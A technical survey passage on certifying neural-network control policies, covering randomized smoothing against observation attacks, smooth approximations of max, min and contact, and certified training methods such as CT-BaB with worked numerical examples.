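The new function multiplies the score by γᵗ, where t is the time step and γ is a discount factor below 1. Trajectories that start close to 0.5 take longer to reach the target, so their value shrinks towards zero and the jump disappears. The function is still positive for exactly the same states. It is Lipschitz if γL_f < 1, where L_f is the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics, so in this example γ has to be below 0.990. For a system with L_f = 2, γ would have to be below 0.5. The value of a target ten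 steps away would then shrink by a factor of more than 1,000, which leaves little margin for errors in a learned approximation.

Because a learned value function can be wrong, the researchers certify it separately. One of their two methods uses the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics to show that all states in a given set can reach the target safely. It can check a small neighbourhood of the current state while the system is running, so it doesn't need a grid over the whole state space. They demonstrated the approach on a race with 12 state variables, in which one small drone had to overtake another. The guarantee assumes that the other drone's acceleration differs from the predicted one by at most 0.1 metres per second squared.

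## Smoothing policies and non-smooth operations

Smoothing a policy means averaging it over small random changes in its input. This removes any jumps, so the covering argument can apply to the result. Researchers also use "smoothing" for replacing max and min in a specification with differentiable formulas, and for softening the physics of contact in a simulator. Each of these changes the object being verified, so a proof about the smoothed version applies to the original only with a bound on the difference between the two.

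### Averaging a policy over input noise

Take the policy that pushes the toy system towards zero with a fixed force, u = −0.6·sign(x). Suppose we add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to x and average the resulting actions. The averaged policy is

ū(x) = −0.6·(2Φ(x/σ) − 1),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. It is steepest at zero, and its Lipschitz constant is 0.48/σ. Averaging any function with values between a and b gives a constant of at most (b − a)/(σ√(2π)), however many inputs the function has. The sign policy reaches this limit.

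| σ | Lipschitz constant of the average | Next state from x = 1, averaged policy, w = 0 | Chance that one noisy reading has the wrong sign at x = 1 | The same at x = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.8 | 0.50 | Almost 0 | 0.003% |
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 2.3% | 21% |
| 5 | 0.096 | 1.005 | 42% | 47% |

With σ = 5, the state leaves the safe set from x = 1 under the averaged policy, even without a disturbance. The policy had to be unsafe because every policy for this system with a constant below 0.15 is unsafe, and 0.48/σ falls below 0.15 once σ exceeds 3.2.

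With σ = 0.5, the averaged policy keeps the next state within ±0.58, so the state never leaves the safe set. That proof covers a controller that computes the average, but not one that acts on a single noisy reading, even though the mean action is the same. At x = 1, the single-reading controller has a 2.3 per cent chance of picking the wrong sign, which sends the state to 1.7. At x = 0.4, it picks the wrong sign about one time in five, which also sends the state outside the safe set, to 1.04. Averaging 100 noisy readings almost removes the problem, since at x = 1 at least 38 of them would need the wrong sign before the worst disturbance could push the state out of the safe set.

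Verifying the original sign policy takes a further step, because its action at each state x differs from the averaged policy's by 1.2·Φ(−|x|/σ). For σ = 0.5, this difference is 0.6 next to zero and 0.027 at x = 1. If we treat the largest difference, 0.6, as an extra disturbance at every state, the bound on the next state grows to ±1.18 and the proof fails. Adding each state's own difference instead gives a bound of ±0.65, which is exact for the sign policy. This bound is tighter because the two policies differ most near zero, where the system has the most room for error.

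### Guarantees for one decision

Smoothing became popular in image classification because it gives guarantees for networks that are too large for other verifiers. In the version that *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) summarises, the smoothed classifier returns the class that the original network outputs most often when Gaussian noise is added to the input. If that class has a probability p above one half, then no change to the input smaller than

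R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the smoothed classifier's answer. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ, and R is the certified radius.

The noisy inputs form a round cloud centred on the true input, and an attacker who changes the input by δ moves the centre of the cloud by δ. If we know only that the network outputs the top class on a noisy input with probability p, the worst case is that the region where it does so ends at a flat boundary and the cloud moves straight towards that boundary. The probability of the top class is then Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ), which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ < R = σΦ⁻¹(p). For the sign policy at x = 1 with σ = 0.5, p is 0.977 and R is 1, exactly the distance to the point where the sign changes.

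The calculation needs only the network's outputs on random samples, so it does not depend on the number of layers or the type of units. It works for images with thousands of pixels, where a grid is infeasible. However, p is an estimate, so the guarantee comes with a confidence level.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, applied this idea to policies that choose from a list of actions. Their policies use a Q-network, which estimates the total future reward for each action and picks the highest. The method averages these estimates over noise. If v₁ and v₂ are the averages for the best and second-best actions, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the choice cannot change within a radius of

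(σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(v₁) − Φ⁻¹(v₂)).

For v₁ = 0.7 and v₂ = 0.5 this is 0.26σ. More noise increases σ but tends to bring v₁ and v₂ closer together, so the best σ depends on the task. Rescaling requires the range of the network's outputs, which Wu and colleagues estimate from a sample of states. They then clip the outputs to that range, so the formula holds even if the estimate is too narrow, but the clipped network may choose different actions from the original.

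A certificate for a smoothed policy may not cover the policy that actually runs. Ahmed (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks*, trained a shared policy for four robots on a small grid. In tests under the strongest attack, the share of robots reaching their goals fell from 95.8 to 2.5 per cent with ordinary training. When training included a term favouring a larger certified radius, the share was 95.0 per cent without an attack and 77.5 per cent under it. The deployed policy acts on readings without added noise, but the certificate covers only a smoothed version, so Ahmed treats the certificate as a check on how smooth the policy is.

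### Why an attacker who adapts breaks the argument

In a closed loop, noise on an early reading affects an early action, and an attacker who sees that action learns something about the noise. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) illustrates the consequence with a two-step episode. Without an attack, the two noisy readings have a round Gaussian distribution in the plane. An attacker with a fixed plan can only shift the whole distribution. But an attacker who raises the second reading after the policy pushes left, and lowers it after the policy pushes right, splits the distribution in two and moves the halves in opposite directions. The result is no longer Gaussian, so an argument that compares two round Gaussians with different centres does not apply.

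Kumar and colleagues repaired the argument for attackers with a total budget B, where the changes ε₁, ε₂, … to the readings satisfy

√(‖ε₁‖² + ‖ε₂‖² + …) ≤ B.

The attacker can spend this budget unevenly, for example by saving it for the moment when the ball reaches the paddle in the video game Pong. The proof replaces this attacker by simpler ones that are at least as dangerous in the worst case:

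1. An attacker gains nothing from acting randomly. Among all the random choices a strategy could make, some fixed sequence does at least as much damage as the average.
2. Once the history up to the last decisions is fixed, the remaining noise is a round cloud again. The worst-case damage then depends on how far the attacker moves the cloud, and not on the direction. The attacker can therefore move the budget for the last step to the step before without reducing the worst-case damage.
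3. Repeating this from the end of the episode to the beginning puts the entire budget into one number of the first reading. The two distributions are now round clouds with different centres, and the calculation for a single decision applies.

If an event has a probability of at least p without an attack, its probability under any such attack is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ).

For p = 0.99, the bound is 91 per cent when B = σ and 63 per cent when B = 2σ. The event can be anything that the episode determines, such as winning a game. The bound applies only to the outcome, so the agent may choose different actions under attack.

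Kumar and colleagues construct a one-step game that attains the formula's bound, so no better formula is possible without more information about the task. In that game, a single reading determines the outcome. Most real tasks depend less on any one reading, but the formula doesn't account for this.

This certificate describes a controller that acts on one noisy reading per step, so it matches a policy that can run in practice, but the noise remains part of the controller. For the sign policy, a push in the wrong direction can take the state out of the safe set from about |x| = 0.32 if the disturbance also pushes outwards. With σ = 0.1, the chance of a wrong sign there is 0.07 per cent, but the certificate can then usefully cover a total budget of only around 0.1. A sensor error of ε at each of T steps uses a budget of ε√T, so over 100 steps a total budget of 0.1 allows an error of only 0.01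 per reading.

### Results on games and control tasks

Kumar and colleagues certified average rewards on four tasks, using 10,000 simulated episodes for each and a confidence level of 95 per cent:

- In Cartpole, the agent balances a pole for up to 200 steps and earns one point for each step that the pole stays up.
- In a shortened Pong, the game ends after the first goal, usually after about 100 steps, and the agent earns one point for scoring it.
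- In Freeway, another video game, the episode ends after 250 steps.
- In Mountain Car, the agent sets a continuous acceleration and earns one point for reaching the destination within 999 steps.

Pong and Freeway use images of 84 by 84 pixels. For some attack budgets on Cartpole and the shortened Pong, the average guaranteed under every attack within the budget was higher than an undefended agent's average under one practical attack. The certificates were therefore strong enough to be useful on these tasks.

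The smoothed agents held up much better in tests than the certificates guaranteed. Kumar and colleagues could not tell whether the certificates were loose or the attack was weak. An attack that changes the average decision may still fail, because the agent acts on one random reading. The agents use several recent readings at once, but the threat model lets the attacker alter each reading only when it first arrives, not later in the agent's memory.

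The method gave no useful guarantee on a full game of Pong, which ends when one player has scored 21 goals. In Pong, one disturbed reading can make the agent concede a goal but has little effect on later rounds, whereas the formula allows for a task in which the first disturbed reading ruins the entire game. As the number of rounds grows, a real attacker needs a larger budget to lower the average reward, but the amount of noise the agent can tolerate stays the same.

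Wu and colleagues compared nine training methods on Pong, Freeway, Cartpole and a highway driving task, using three kinds of lower bound on reward. They limit the attacker to ε per step over H steps, for a total budget of ε√H. Their simplest bound, which uses a Lipschitz constant for the average reward, is loose. For a game with a reward of 0 or 1 and a 99 per cent success rate, with ε√H = σ, it guarantees an average of only 0.19, compared with 0.91 from the formula above.

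The second kind concerns percentiles. With the same budget, the median reward under attack is at least the 16th percentile of the reward without an attack. Mu, Soriano Marcolino and colleagues (2023) object in *ReCePS* that the certificates in *CROP* do not cover adaptive attackers. But the percentile formula is the one Kumar and colleagues later proved for such attackers, with B = ε√H, so their theorem supports this bound too.

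The third kind comes closest to the proofs of earlier sections. At each state, the method uses the certified radii to find which actions an attacker could provoke. It builds a tree of all the trajectories these actions could produce and takes the lowest reward among them as a lower bound. The bound holds however the attacker chooses among these actions. But the environment must be deterministic, the bound applies to only one starting state, and the tree can grow exponentially. On Freeway, the bound often equalled the reward under an actual attack, so in those cases it could not have been higher. On Pong, it was above zero only for small attacks and little noise.

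The best training method also depended on the game. RadialRL, which trains against a bound on the worst-case loss, had the strongest certificates on Freeway. A method that penalises changes in action under small perturbations did best on Pong. The certified radius in Pong rose and fell periodically with the ball's movement, which suggests that a designer could concentrate training on the moments when the policy is vulnerable.

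Mu and colleagues search directly for the lowest mean reward among all distributions of episodes within a certain distance of the unattacked distribution. This is a convex optimisation problem, which standard software solves reliably. They obtained higher guaranteed rewards than the method of Kumar and colleagues for larger attack budgets, especially on Freeway, using 10,000 episodes at 99 per cent confidence. The advantage shrank as the noise increased.

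This improvement must come from how the method handles limited data. If we knew the exact reward distribution, no method could beat the earlier bound without using facts about the task, because the one-step game can attain that bound at every reward level at once. With limited data, the choice of estimate makes a large difference. At 95 per cent confidence, 10,000 episodes without a failure give a success probability of at least 98.6 per cent using an estimate designed for the whole reward distribution, and at least 99.97 per cent using an estimate for this one event. With B = σ, the corresponding guarantees under attack are 89 and 99.2 per cent.

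Mu and colleagues also cover attackers who change the agent's actions instead of its readings. The agent deliberately picks its worst action with a fixed probability at every step, and the certificate bounds the effect of a given number of changed actions. In Cartpole, a higher probability of bad actions gave stronger certificates. The method seems impractical for a vehicle because it requires taking bad actions on purpose.

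More recent work tries to train policies that lose less reward to smoothing. Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *CAMP in the Odyssey*, point out that the guaranteed reward falls quickly towards zero as the attack budget grows. Earlier methods simply added noise during training. CAMP also rewards the network for a larger certified radius, using a formula that shows how much the target matters. If every sampled episode earned at least r, and p is a lower bound on the probability of earning that much, the average reward stays above a target ξ for budgets up to

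σ·(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(ξ/r)).

For r = 100 and p = 0.99, this is 2.3σ for a target of 50 but 0.7σ for a target of 95. A second network, trained in the usual way, keeps the estimates of future reward from drifting. On tasks with a fixed list of actions, CAMP achieved up to twice the certified reward of earlier training methods.

### Why a reward bound is not a safety proof

A guaranteed average reward can hide failures. In Cartpole, an average of 190 out of 200 could mean that every pole falls at step 190, or that one pole in twenty falls immediately and the rest stay up for the whole episode. To draw conclusions about safety, we have to apply the theorem to the event "no unsafe state during the episode" instead of to the reward.

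Cartpole happens to allow this, because the agent earns the point for step t only if the pole is still up. Kumar and colleagues certified each of the 200 steps separately, and the bound for the last step is a lower limit on the probability that the pole never falls. This is a probabilistic safety guarantee, but the probability is not very high. Even after 10,000 episodes without a fall, the formula guarantees 99.2 per cent for B = σ and 92 per cent for B = 2σ. To guarantee a failure rate of one in a million with B = σ, the failure rate without an attack would have to be below about one in 200 million, which random testing cannot establish in a reasonable time.

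The guarantee also averages over starting states. If one state in a thousand always leads to a crash, the policy can still have a success rate of 99.9 per cent. A reachability proof has to cover every starting state, so it would fail for such a policy. The theorem protects only against false readings. Stronger wind or a heavier pole changes the system itself, so p would no longer be correct.

### Smooth versions of max and min

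A different kind of smoothing is common in training, where max and min cause trouble because their gradients jump or ignore most of their inputs. The usual replacement for the maximum of N numbers is the log-sum-exp function,

smax(z) = (1/β)·ln(e^(βz₁) + … + e^(βz_N)),

where a larger β gives a closer approximation. The sum is at least as large as its largest term and at most N times as large, so

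max(z) ≤ smax(z) ≤ max(z) + ln(N)/β.

The smooth minimum, smin(z) = −smax(−z), lies between min(z) − ln(N)/β and min(z). The smooth maximum is therefore never below the true maximum, and the smooth minimum is never above the true minimum.

*A Policy Search Method For Temporal Logic Specified Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Li, Ma and Belta, 2017) uses these functions to turn a specification into a reward. The score is positive if the trajectory satisfies the specification and negative if it violates it. "Always" becomes a minimum over time and "eventually" a maximum. Suppose the state x must eventually lie between 5 and 10, and the trajectory is 11, 6, 7. The smaller of x − 5 and 10 − x is −1, 1 and 2 at the three steps, so the score is the maximum, 2. Smoothing both the minimum and the maximum with β = 1 gives 2.12.

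For "always", the smoothing error is safe, because a positive smooth minimum implies a positive true minimum. For "eventually", the error can give a failure a positive score. With 200 steps and β = 100, ln(N)/β is 0.053, and a robot that stays 0.04 short of its goal for the whole episode gets a smooth score of 0.013. A proof here is therefore sound only if it requires the smooth score to exceed 0.053. When a specification nests several operators, the errors add up, and we have to subtract ln(N)/β for each maximum but not for the minimums.

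These directions reverse if a high number is bad. *Policy Gradient Method For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Zou, 2022) studies policies that minimise cost when the system has a small probability R of jumping to the worst possible state. Its smooth maximum overestimates the cost, so a smooth cost below the limit implies a true cost below it. But the smooth maximum is applied at every step, and the errors accumulate to as much as γR·ln(N)/((1 − γ)β) for N states. With γ = 0.99, R = 0.1, N = 1,000 and β = 100, each application is off by at most 0.07, but the total cost can be off by 0.68. Increasing β reduces the error but makes the gradient change more abruptly, so training needs smaller steps.

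At a fixed β, smoothing can also change which policy is optimal for some specifications, although Li, Ma and Belta state that the optimum stays the same. Suppose one trajectory has safety margins of 1 and 1, and another has margins of 0.9 and 5. The first has the larger true minimum, but with β = 1 its smooth minimum is 0.31, compared with 0.88 for the second. Training on the smooth minimum would therefore favor the second trajectory.

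If the smooth function is part of the policy or the dynamics, knowing the direction of a single error is not enough, because errors can combine. For example, many actuators limit an action z to the range from −1 to 1, which equals ReLU(z + 1) − ReLU(z − 1) − 1. Smoothing both ReLUs introduces errors with opposite signs, so the result may be too high or too low by up to ln(2)/β. The proof must treat this error as an additional disturbance. However, verification rarely needs the smooth version. Since max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b), a verifier that handles ReLU units can also handle max, min and clipping, so a designer can train with the smooth functions and then verify the original ones.

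### Smoothing contact

Contact causes a similar problem in robotics. *Leveraging Randomized Smoothing for Optimal Control of Nonsmooth Dynamical Systems* (Le Lidec, Schramm and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a robot that has to lift a cube from the floor. A small upward force doesn't move the cube, so the gradient is zero, and an optimiser that starts with no force gets no indication that it should pull harder.

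Averaging over noise in the force solves this. If the cube weighs 10 newtons, an upward force F leaves a net force of max(F − 10, 0). With noise of 5 newtons, the average net force at F = 0 is 0.04 newtons and increases with F, which gives the optimiser a direction to follow. Le Lidec and colleagues add noise only to the controls, so the simulator visits only states that the robot can reach, and they reduce the noise as the optimisation proceeds. They also suggest that one reason reinforcement learning copes well with contact is that its random exploration averages over actions in the same way.

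However, at F = 10 the smoothed simulator predicts a net upward force of 2 newtons, while the real cube stays on the floor. A proof that the robot lifts the cube in the smoothed simulator may therefore not hold for the real cube. We can account for this error by modeling it as a disturbance in the proof. In this example, the smoothed force is never too low and is too high by at most 0.4 times the standard deviation of the noise, so the disturbance bound shrinks with the noise.

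This works because the net force is continuous, although it has a corner. Dry friction is harder because, much like the sign policy, it jumps from one direction to the other when a sliding object reverses. Close to zero velocity, the smoothed friction is almost zero while the real friction is at full strength, and reducing the noise only narrows the range of velocities where this happens. A single allowance for all states would therefore have to be as large as the friction. The proof needs either an allowance that varies with the state, as with the sign policy, or separate cases for sliding in each direction and for sticking.

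## Training a policy so that it can be verified

Policies that behave identically can differ greatly in how tightly a verifier can bound them, so training can make a policy easier to verify as well as safer. For the toy system, consider a family of networks with one member for each number a ≥ 0:

u = −a·ReLU(x) + a·ReLU(−x) + (a − 0.6)·(ReLU(x + 1) − 1).

For x between −1 and 1, the last unit is always active, so the third term equals (a − 0.6)x. The first two terms add up to −ax. Every network in the family therefore outputs −0.6x, and a = 0.6 gives the policy used so far. But linear bounds with slope α = 0.5 place the next state within ±(0.55 + 0.5a). These bounds widen as a grows because the approximation errors add up, even though the large weights cancel in the network's output. For a = 0 the bound is ±0.55, which is the exact range, and for a = 0.6 it is ±0.85. For a = 2 it is ±1.55,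 and even the best slope only reduces it to ±1.05, so the proof fails unless the verifier splits the interval.

The same thing happens in trained policies. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett, 2025) compares two policies for a simple vehicle whose state is its position and heading. Both were trained to reach a goal, with a penalty on the volume of the enclosures that linear bounds produce. The penalty weight was 4 for one policy and 0.05 for the other. Their sampled trajectories were almost identical, but the enclosures were much tighter for the policy with the larger weight. A designer can therefore sometimes make a policy easier to verify without noticeably changing what it does.

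### Training on counterexamples

The most common way to involve a verifier in training is counterexample-guided training. It repeats three steps:

1. Search for states that violate the property.
2. Adjust the policy, and the certificate if there is one, to remove the violations at these states.
3. Search again, and stop when no violations turn up.

The docking study by Mandal and colleagues used this approach with the exact verifier Marabou, so the last search proved the property by finding no violations. Exact searches are slow, so many methods instead follow the gradient towards larger violations. If a gradient search finds none, a separate verifier still has to prove the property.

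That proof can take far longer than the training, because removing counterexamples does not tighten the bounds. In the toy family, no network has a counterexample, so the training loss is zero for both a = 0 and a = 2, and training does not favor the network that is easier to verify.

*Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) is the main example of this imbalance. Its method trains a policy to make a planar quadrotor hover, along with a Lyapunov function. Training took about eight minutes, but verification took 1.1 hours. In the output-feedback version of the task, the policy doesn't receive the full state, and another network estimates it from lidar readings. Training took about as long, and verification took 8.9 hours.

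### Using the bound as a loss

Certified training optimises the verifier's bound directly. Linear bounds are differentiable, so a training program can calculate how each weight affects the bound and adjust the weights to tighten it.

For the toy family with α = 0.5, the bound on the next state must be at most 1. The loss is then

max(0.55 + 0.5a − 1, 0).

It is positive for a > 0.9 and increases with a, so gradient descent reduces a from 2 to 0.9. The verifier can then prove safety, although the policy's actions in the safe set have not changed.

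Certified training comes from image classification, where the guarantee usually covers a small neighbourhood around each training image. A controller needs a guarantee over a whole region of states, and a single bound over such a region is usually too loose. Dividing the region into a fine grid would tighten the bounds but waste most of the computation on parts that are easy to verify.

### Splitting the hard regions during training

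Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, solve this problem by splitting regions as training proceeds. Their method, CT-BaB, trains a policy and a Lyapunov function V together. As in the level-set check described earlier, every state x in a box with V(x) < ρ must have a next state x′ that lies in the box and satisfies V(x′) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x). Let D(x) be the amount by which x′ violates these two requirements, or zero if it meets both. The violation at x is

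g(x) = min(ρ − V(x), D(x)).

The function g(x) is positive only if x is inside the level set and its next state breaks a requirement. The goal is to prove that g(x) ≤ 0 throughout the box. The function V is zero at the target and positive everywhere else by construction, so these conditions need no check.

Training proceeds as follows:

1. The program divides the box into a coarse grid. For the quadrotor with full state information, this gives 46,336 subregions.
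2. For each subregion, it computes an upper bound on g. The loss is the amount by which this bound exceeds a small negative margin, averaged over the subregions.
3. A gradient search looks for the worst actual violation in each subregion. This adds a second term to the loss, with a very small weight, so that training removes real counterexamples early.
4. After each pass through the data, the program halves every subregion whose bound is still positive. It tries each dimension and chooses the one that gives the lowest total loss for the two halves.
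5. When training ends, α,β-CROWN checks the whole box, with further splitting where necessary.

These terms alone would allow a useless solution. The condition applies only inside the level set, so training could satisfy it by making V larger than ρ almost everywhere. CT-BaB therefore draws random states from the box and measures the share that lies inside the level set. If the share is below a chosen target, the loss penalises high values of V at the sampled states outside it.

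The final check can also reuse the subregions from training. Otherwise, the verifier has to start from the whole box and compute again where splitting is needed.

### What CT-BaB gained on the quadrotor

The table compares CT-BaB with the counterexample-guided method of Yang and colleagues. The last column gives the volume of the verified region of attraction. Volumes are comparable only within the same setting.

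| Setting | Method | Training | Verification | Total | Region volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full state, 6 variables | Yang and colleagues | 8.1 min | 1.1 h | 1.24 h | 3.29 |
| Full state, 6 variables | CT-BaB | 1.5 h | 49 s | 1.51 h | 54.39 |
| Output feedback, 8 variables | Yang and colleagues | 7.5 min | 8.9 h | 9.02 h | 6.7 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Output feedback, 8 variables | CT-BaB | 2.0 h | 0.8 h | 2.8 h | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |

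With full state information, verification was 80 times faster and the region 16 times larger. Under output feedback, verification was 11 times faster and the region 164 times larger. But with full state information, CT-BaB took longer once training time was included. CT-BaB moves work from verification to training, so it saves time overall only when verification would otherwise be very slow.

The verification times also depend on reusing the subregions. Without them, the check took 144 seconds instead of 49 with full state information, and did not finish within 12 hours under output feedback. The policy and Lyapunov function were the same with and without the subregions, so reusing them was essential to the output-feedback proof.

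The volume ratios make the improvement look larger than it is in any one direction. If the region grew equally in all eight dimensions, a volume 164 times larger would make it only 1.9 times as wide. The verified region still fills only about 0.1 per cent of the box under study. This is partly because the quadratic Lyapunov function has ellipsoidal level sets, and even an ellipsoid that touches every side of an eight-dimensional box fills just 1.6 per cent of it.

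Training did not complete the proof. At the end of training with full state information, the program had 29 million subregions and could verify 95.6 per cent of them without further splitting. α,β-CROWN then had to examine another 154 million regions. Under output feedback, it had to examine 2.7 billion. An easy version of the pendulum task, with two state variables, needed only 12 regions. Splitting states takes a lot of computation in higher dimensions, even when training has tightened the bounds and the policies have only eight units per hidden layer, as these do. Shi and colleagues suggest splitting on the network's internal units instead, but they have tested CT-BaB only on systems with up to eight variables.

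The experiments don't measure how much certified training reduces reward, because the only task is to reach the target and stay there. A Lyapunov function guarantees that a policy does this, but a policy that wastes energy could have an equally good Lyapunov function.

### Safety over a growing horizon

In *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024) combine certified training with an ordinary reward. They aim to guarantee that the system stays safe for the first K steps from every state in a given starting set, which is a more limited guarantee than an invariant set provides.

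Training for a long horizon from the start is difficult, because the enclosures are so loose that they overlap obstacles almost everywhere. Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik therefore use a curriculum, which trains the policy to be verifiably safe at step 1, then at step 2, and so on. At each stage k, the program divides the starting set into boxes and computes an enclosure of the states reachable from each box after k steps. It then trains the policy again on the boxes whose enclosures overlap the unsafe set.

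The loss combines the usual objective of safe reinforcement learning with a penalty on these overlaps. If an obstacle occupies the interval from p to q and the enclosure runs from l to h, the penalty is

max(h − p, 0) · max(q − l, 0).

The penalty is zero if the enclosure lies entirely on one side of the obstacle and positive if they overlap. With an obstacle from 0.4 to 0.6 and an enclosure from 0.3 to 0.45, the penalty is 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.015. Training can reduce it by moving the trajectories away from the obstacle or by tightening the enclosure.

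A policy that learns to be safe at step 30 may become unsafe at step 10. To prevent this, the program keeps a buffer of starting boxes whose enclosures came close to the unsafe set at earlier stages. Every later update includes these boxes and the step at which each one's enclosure came close.

The memory needed to compute gradients through the unrolled loop grows with the horizon. Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik limit memory use by splitting the horizon into stretches. The enclosure at the end of one stretch becomes the starting box for the next, and the program computes gradients only through the last stretch. For a 20-step horizon in a lane-following task, this cut the time for 20 training epochs from 186 to 25 seconds. The new boxes bring back the wrapping effect, but training counteracts it by favouring policies with tight enclosures.

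Some starting boxes may remain unverified after the curriculum. The program groups these by the obstacle the system might hit or the limit it might violate, fine-tunes a copy of the policy for each group, and repeats this until every box has a verified policy. At run time, the controller looks up the starting state and uses the policy verified for its box. With a single policy, about 97 per cent of starting boxes were verified for the two planar quadrotor tasks and 75 per cent for a quadrotor in three dimensions. Additional policies raised these figures to 100 per cent.

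### Five tasks and what the proofs cover

Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik compared their method with five existing methods for safe reinforcement learning, none of which trains on verified bounds. Each "best baseline" column gives the best result among the five, so the two columns may refer to different methods.

| Task | State variables | Steps verified | Best baseline | Average reward | Best baseline |
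|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane following | 3 | 80 | 8 | 214 | 383 |
| Driving around moving obstacles | 4 | 50 | 13 | 401 | 393 |
| Planar quadrotor, fixed obstacles | 6 | 50 | 14 | 401 | 411 |
| Planar quadrotor, moving obstacles | 6 | 50 | 8 | 364 | 374 |
| Quadrotor in three dimensions | 12 | 15 | 4 | 122 | 145 |

Reward was 44 per cent lower than the best baseline's in lane following, but no lower in driving around obstacles. For the three-dimensional quadrotor, it was 16 per cent lower than the best baseline's, but that baseline was unsafe from nearly 12 per cent of starting states.

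The number of verified steps exaggerates the difference on lane following, because a single unverified box ends the count. One baseline, RESPO, could be proved safe for all 80 steps from 99.8 per cent of the boxes, but for only 7 steps from all of them. The difference was larger for the planar quadrotor with moving obstacles. Four of the five baselines were not proved safe for 50 steps from any box, and the fifth was proved safe for 50 steps from 57 per cent of them.

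Each step lasts 0.02 seconds for the quadrotors, so the 50-step proofs cover one second of flight, and the 15-step proof for the 12-variable quadrotor covers 0.3 seconds. In tests, the new policies stayed safe for all 500 steps, or ten seconds, from each of ten million sampled starting states. If the samples were independent, this rules out failure rates above about three in ten million with 95 per cent confidence, but it is not a proof.

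As in the LSNC-ReLU problems, the proofs cover small networks that approximate the dynamics, here with two layers of 6 to 16 units. Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik acknowledge that an invariant set would give a stronger guarantee, but they chose a finite horizon because invariant sets have proved very hard to find except for simple systems.

### Training on enclosures alone

Training can also use only the enclosures, without a reward. Chaudhury and colleagues use a loss that penalises the distance from each enclosure's centre to the goal, any overlap with obstacles, and the enclosure's volume. They trained one policy to steer the simple vehicle around two obstacles in 24 steps, and another to fly a simplified quadrotor with six state variables for 20 steps. In both cases, no enclosure overlapped an obstacle.

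A further term encourages consecutive enclosures to keep the same size and position. In one run of the vehicle task, the enclosure at step 23 lay entirely inside the one at step 22. By the argument for invariant sets, the vehicle can never leave the step 22 enclosure, so training with a finite horizon produced a guarantee for unlimited time. But the invariant set was about 5.5 units long, while the goal was a square with sides of 1 unit, so the proof doesn't show that the vehicle stays at the goal.

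These penalties don't guarantee safety, because good progress towards the goal can offset the penalty for a small overlap with an obstacle. Only a check that the final enclosures miss every obstacle proves safety. This check is fast because the policy was trained for these bounds. Chaudhury and colleagues want it to be fast enough to repeat while the system is running, in case the obstacles or the goal change.

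Linear bounds work well for discrete steps, but a physical system also moves between actions. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) provides enclosures of continuous motion that can be used in training. Its tool, DiffReach, represents each set as a simple Taylor model, a linear function of the starting state plus an interval. DiffReach requires the upper and lower bounds on the neural network to have the same slope, so the network's output has the same form as its input. This preserves the link between state and action that was lost when α,β-CROWN was combined with Flow*.

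DiffReach runs on a graphics processor and computes gradients through the whole calculation. The loss for training a controller is the error in following a reference plus a penalty on the total width of the enclosures. Early in training, a long horizon can produce huge enclosures with useless gradients, so training begins with one step and gradually extends the horizon. On a quadrotor and on a robot that pushes a T-shaped object, Shen and Chou report much tighter enclosures with only a slight loss in performance.

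The improvement weakens over longer horizons. For the quadrotor controller, the median enclosure had 1.9 times the volume of the sampled reachable set at the original horizon, and 18.6 times its volume when the horizon was five times as long. These medians exclude the 42 per cent of runs in which the enclosure became infinite. Splitting the starting ranges of the quadrotor's three angles into eight pieces reduced the ratio to 6.2 and the share of infinite enclosures to 24 per cent. Training can therefore reduce the growth of enclosures, but it doesn't remove the need for splitting or for a certificate that covers unlimited time.

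The tool can handle many more variables. For six quadrotors that pull on one another, with 72 state variables, DiffReach computed enclosures for 100 steps in 0.2 seconds, and these were on average 1.37 times the size of the range of sampled positions. The test analyzed a given system, so it shows that the calculation is fast enough for a training loop, but not that anyone has trained a verified controller for a system of that size.

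### When zero loss is a proof

If the loss contains only sound bounds and covers the entire region, training can end with a proof. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov, 2026) does this for contraction, which means that the distance between any two trajectories of the closed loop shrinks exponentially. Contraction is useful for following a planned path because the path is itself a trajectory, so the actual motion converges towards it.

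A second network defines the distance between trajectories, since the ordinary distance may briefly grow even when the system is contracting. The condition is that a state-dependent matrix has no positive eigenvalues anywhere in the region. Linear bounds give an interval for each entry of this matrix, and the loss is the largest eigenvalue these intervals allow, or zero if none is positive.

How the matrix is written affects the bounds. For a system with one state variable, the same quantity can be written as

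2θ²J + 2θr + 2cθ² or 2θ(r + θ(J + c)),

where θ describes the distance measure, r is its rate of change, J is the slope of the dynamics and c is the required rate of contraction. Suppose θ lies between 0.5 and 1, r between −2 and −1.5, and J between −1 and 1, with c = 0.5. Interval arithmetic gives a range of −5.75 to 1.5 for the first form and −5 to 0 for the second. Only the second proves that the quantity is never positive. The first form uses θ more often, and the verifier treats each occurrence as if it could have a different value.

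For a system with n variables, the matrix has n² entries. Checking every combination of their upper and lower limits would take 2^(n²) calculations, which is more than 10³⁰ for n = 10. A theorem about interval matrices reduces this to 2ⁿ calculations, or 1,024 for n = 10. Each additional variable still doubles the work, so 30 variables would require about a billion calculations for each subregion.

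Harapanahalli and colleagues trained a policy for a quadrotor with ten state variables. They began with a small region, enlarged it whenever the loss reached zero, and covered the full region after 644 seconds. The full region extends 10 metres from the centre along each axis and includes roll and pitch angles of up to 22.5 degrees. Because the proof is already part of the loss, they needed no separate verification.

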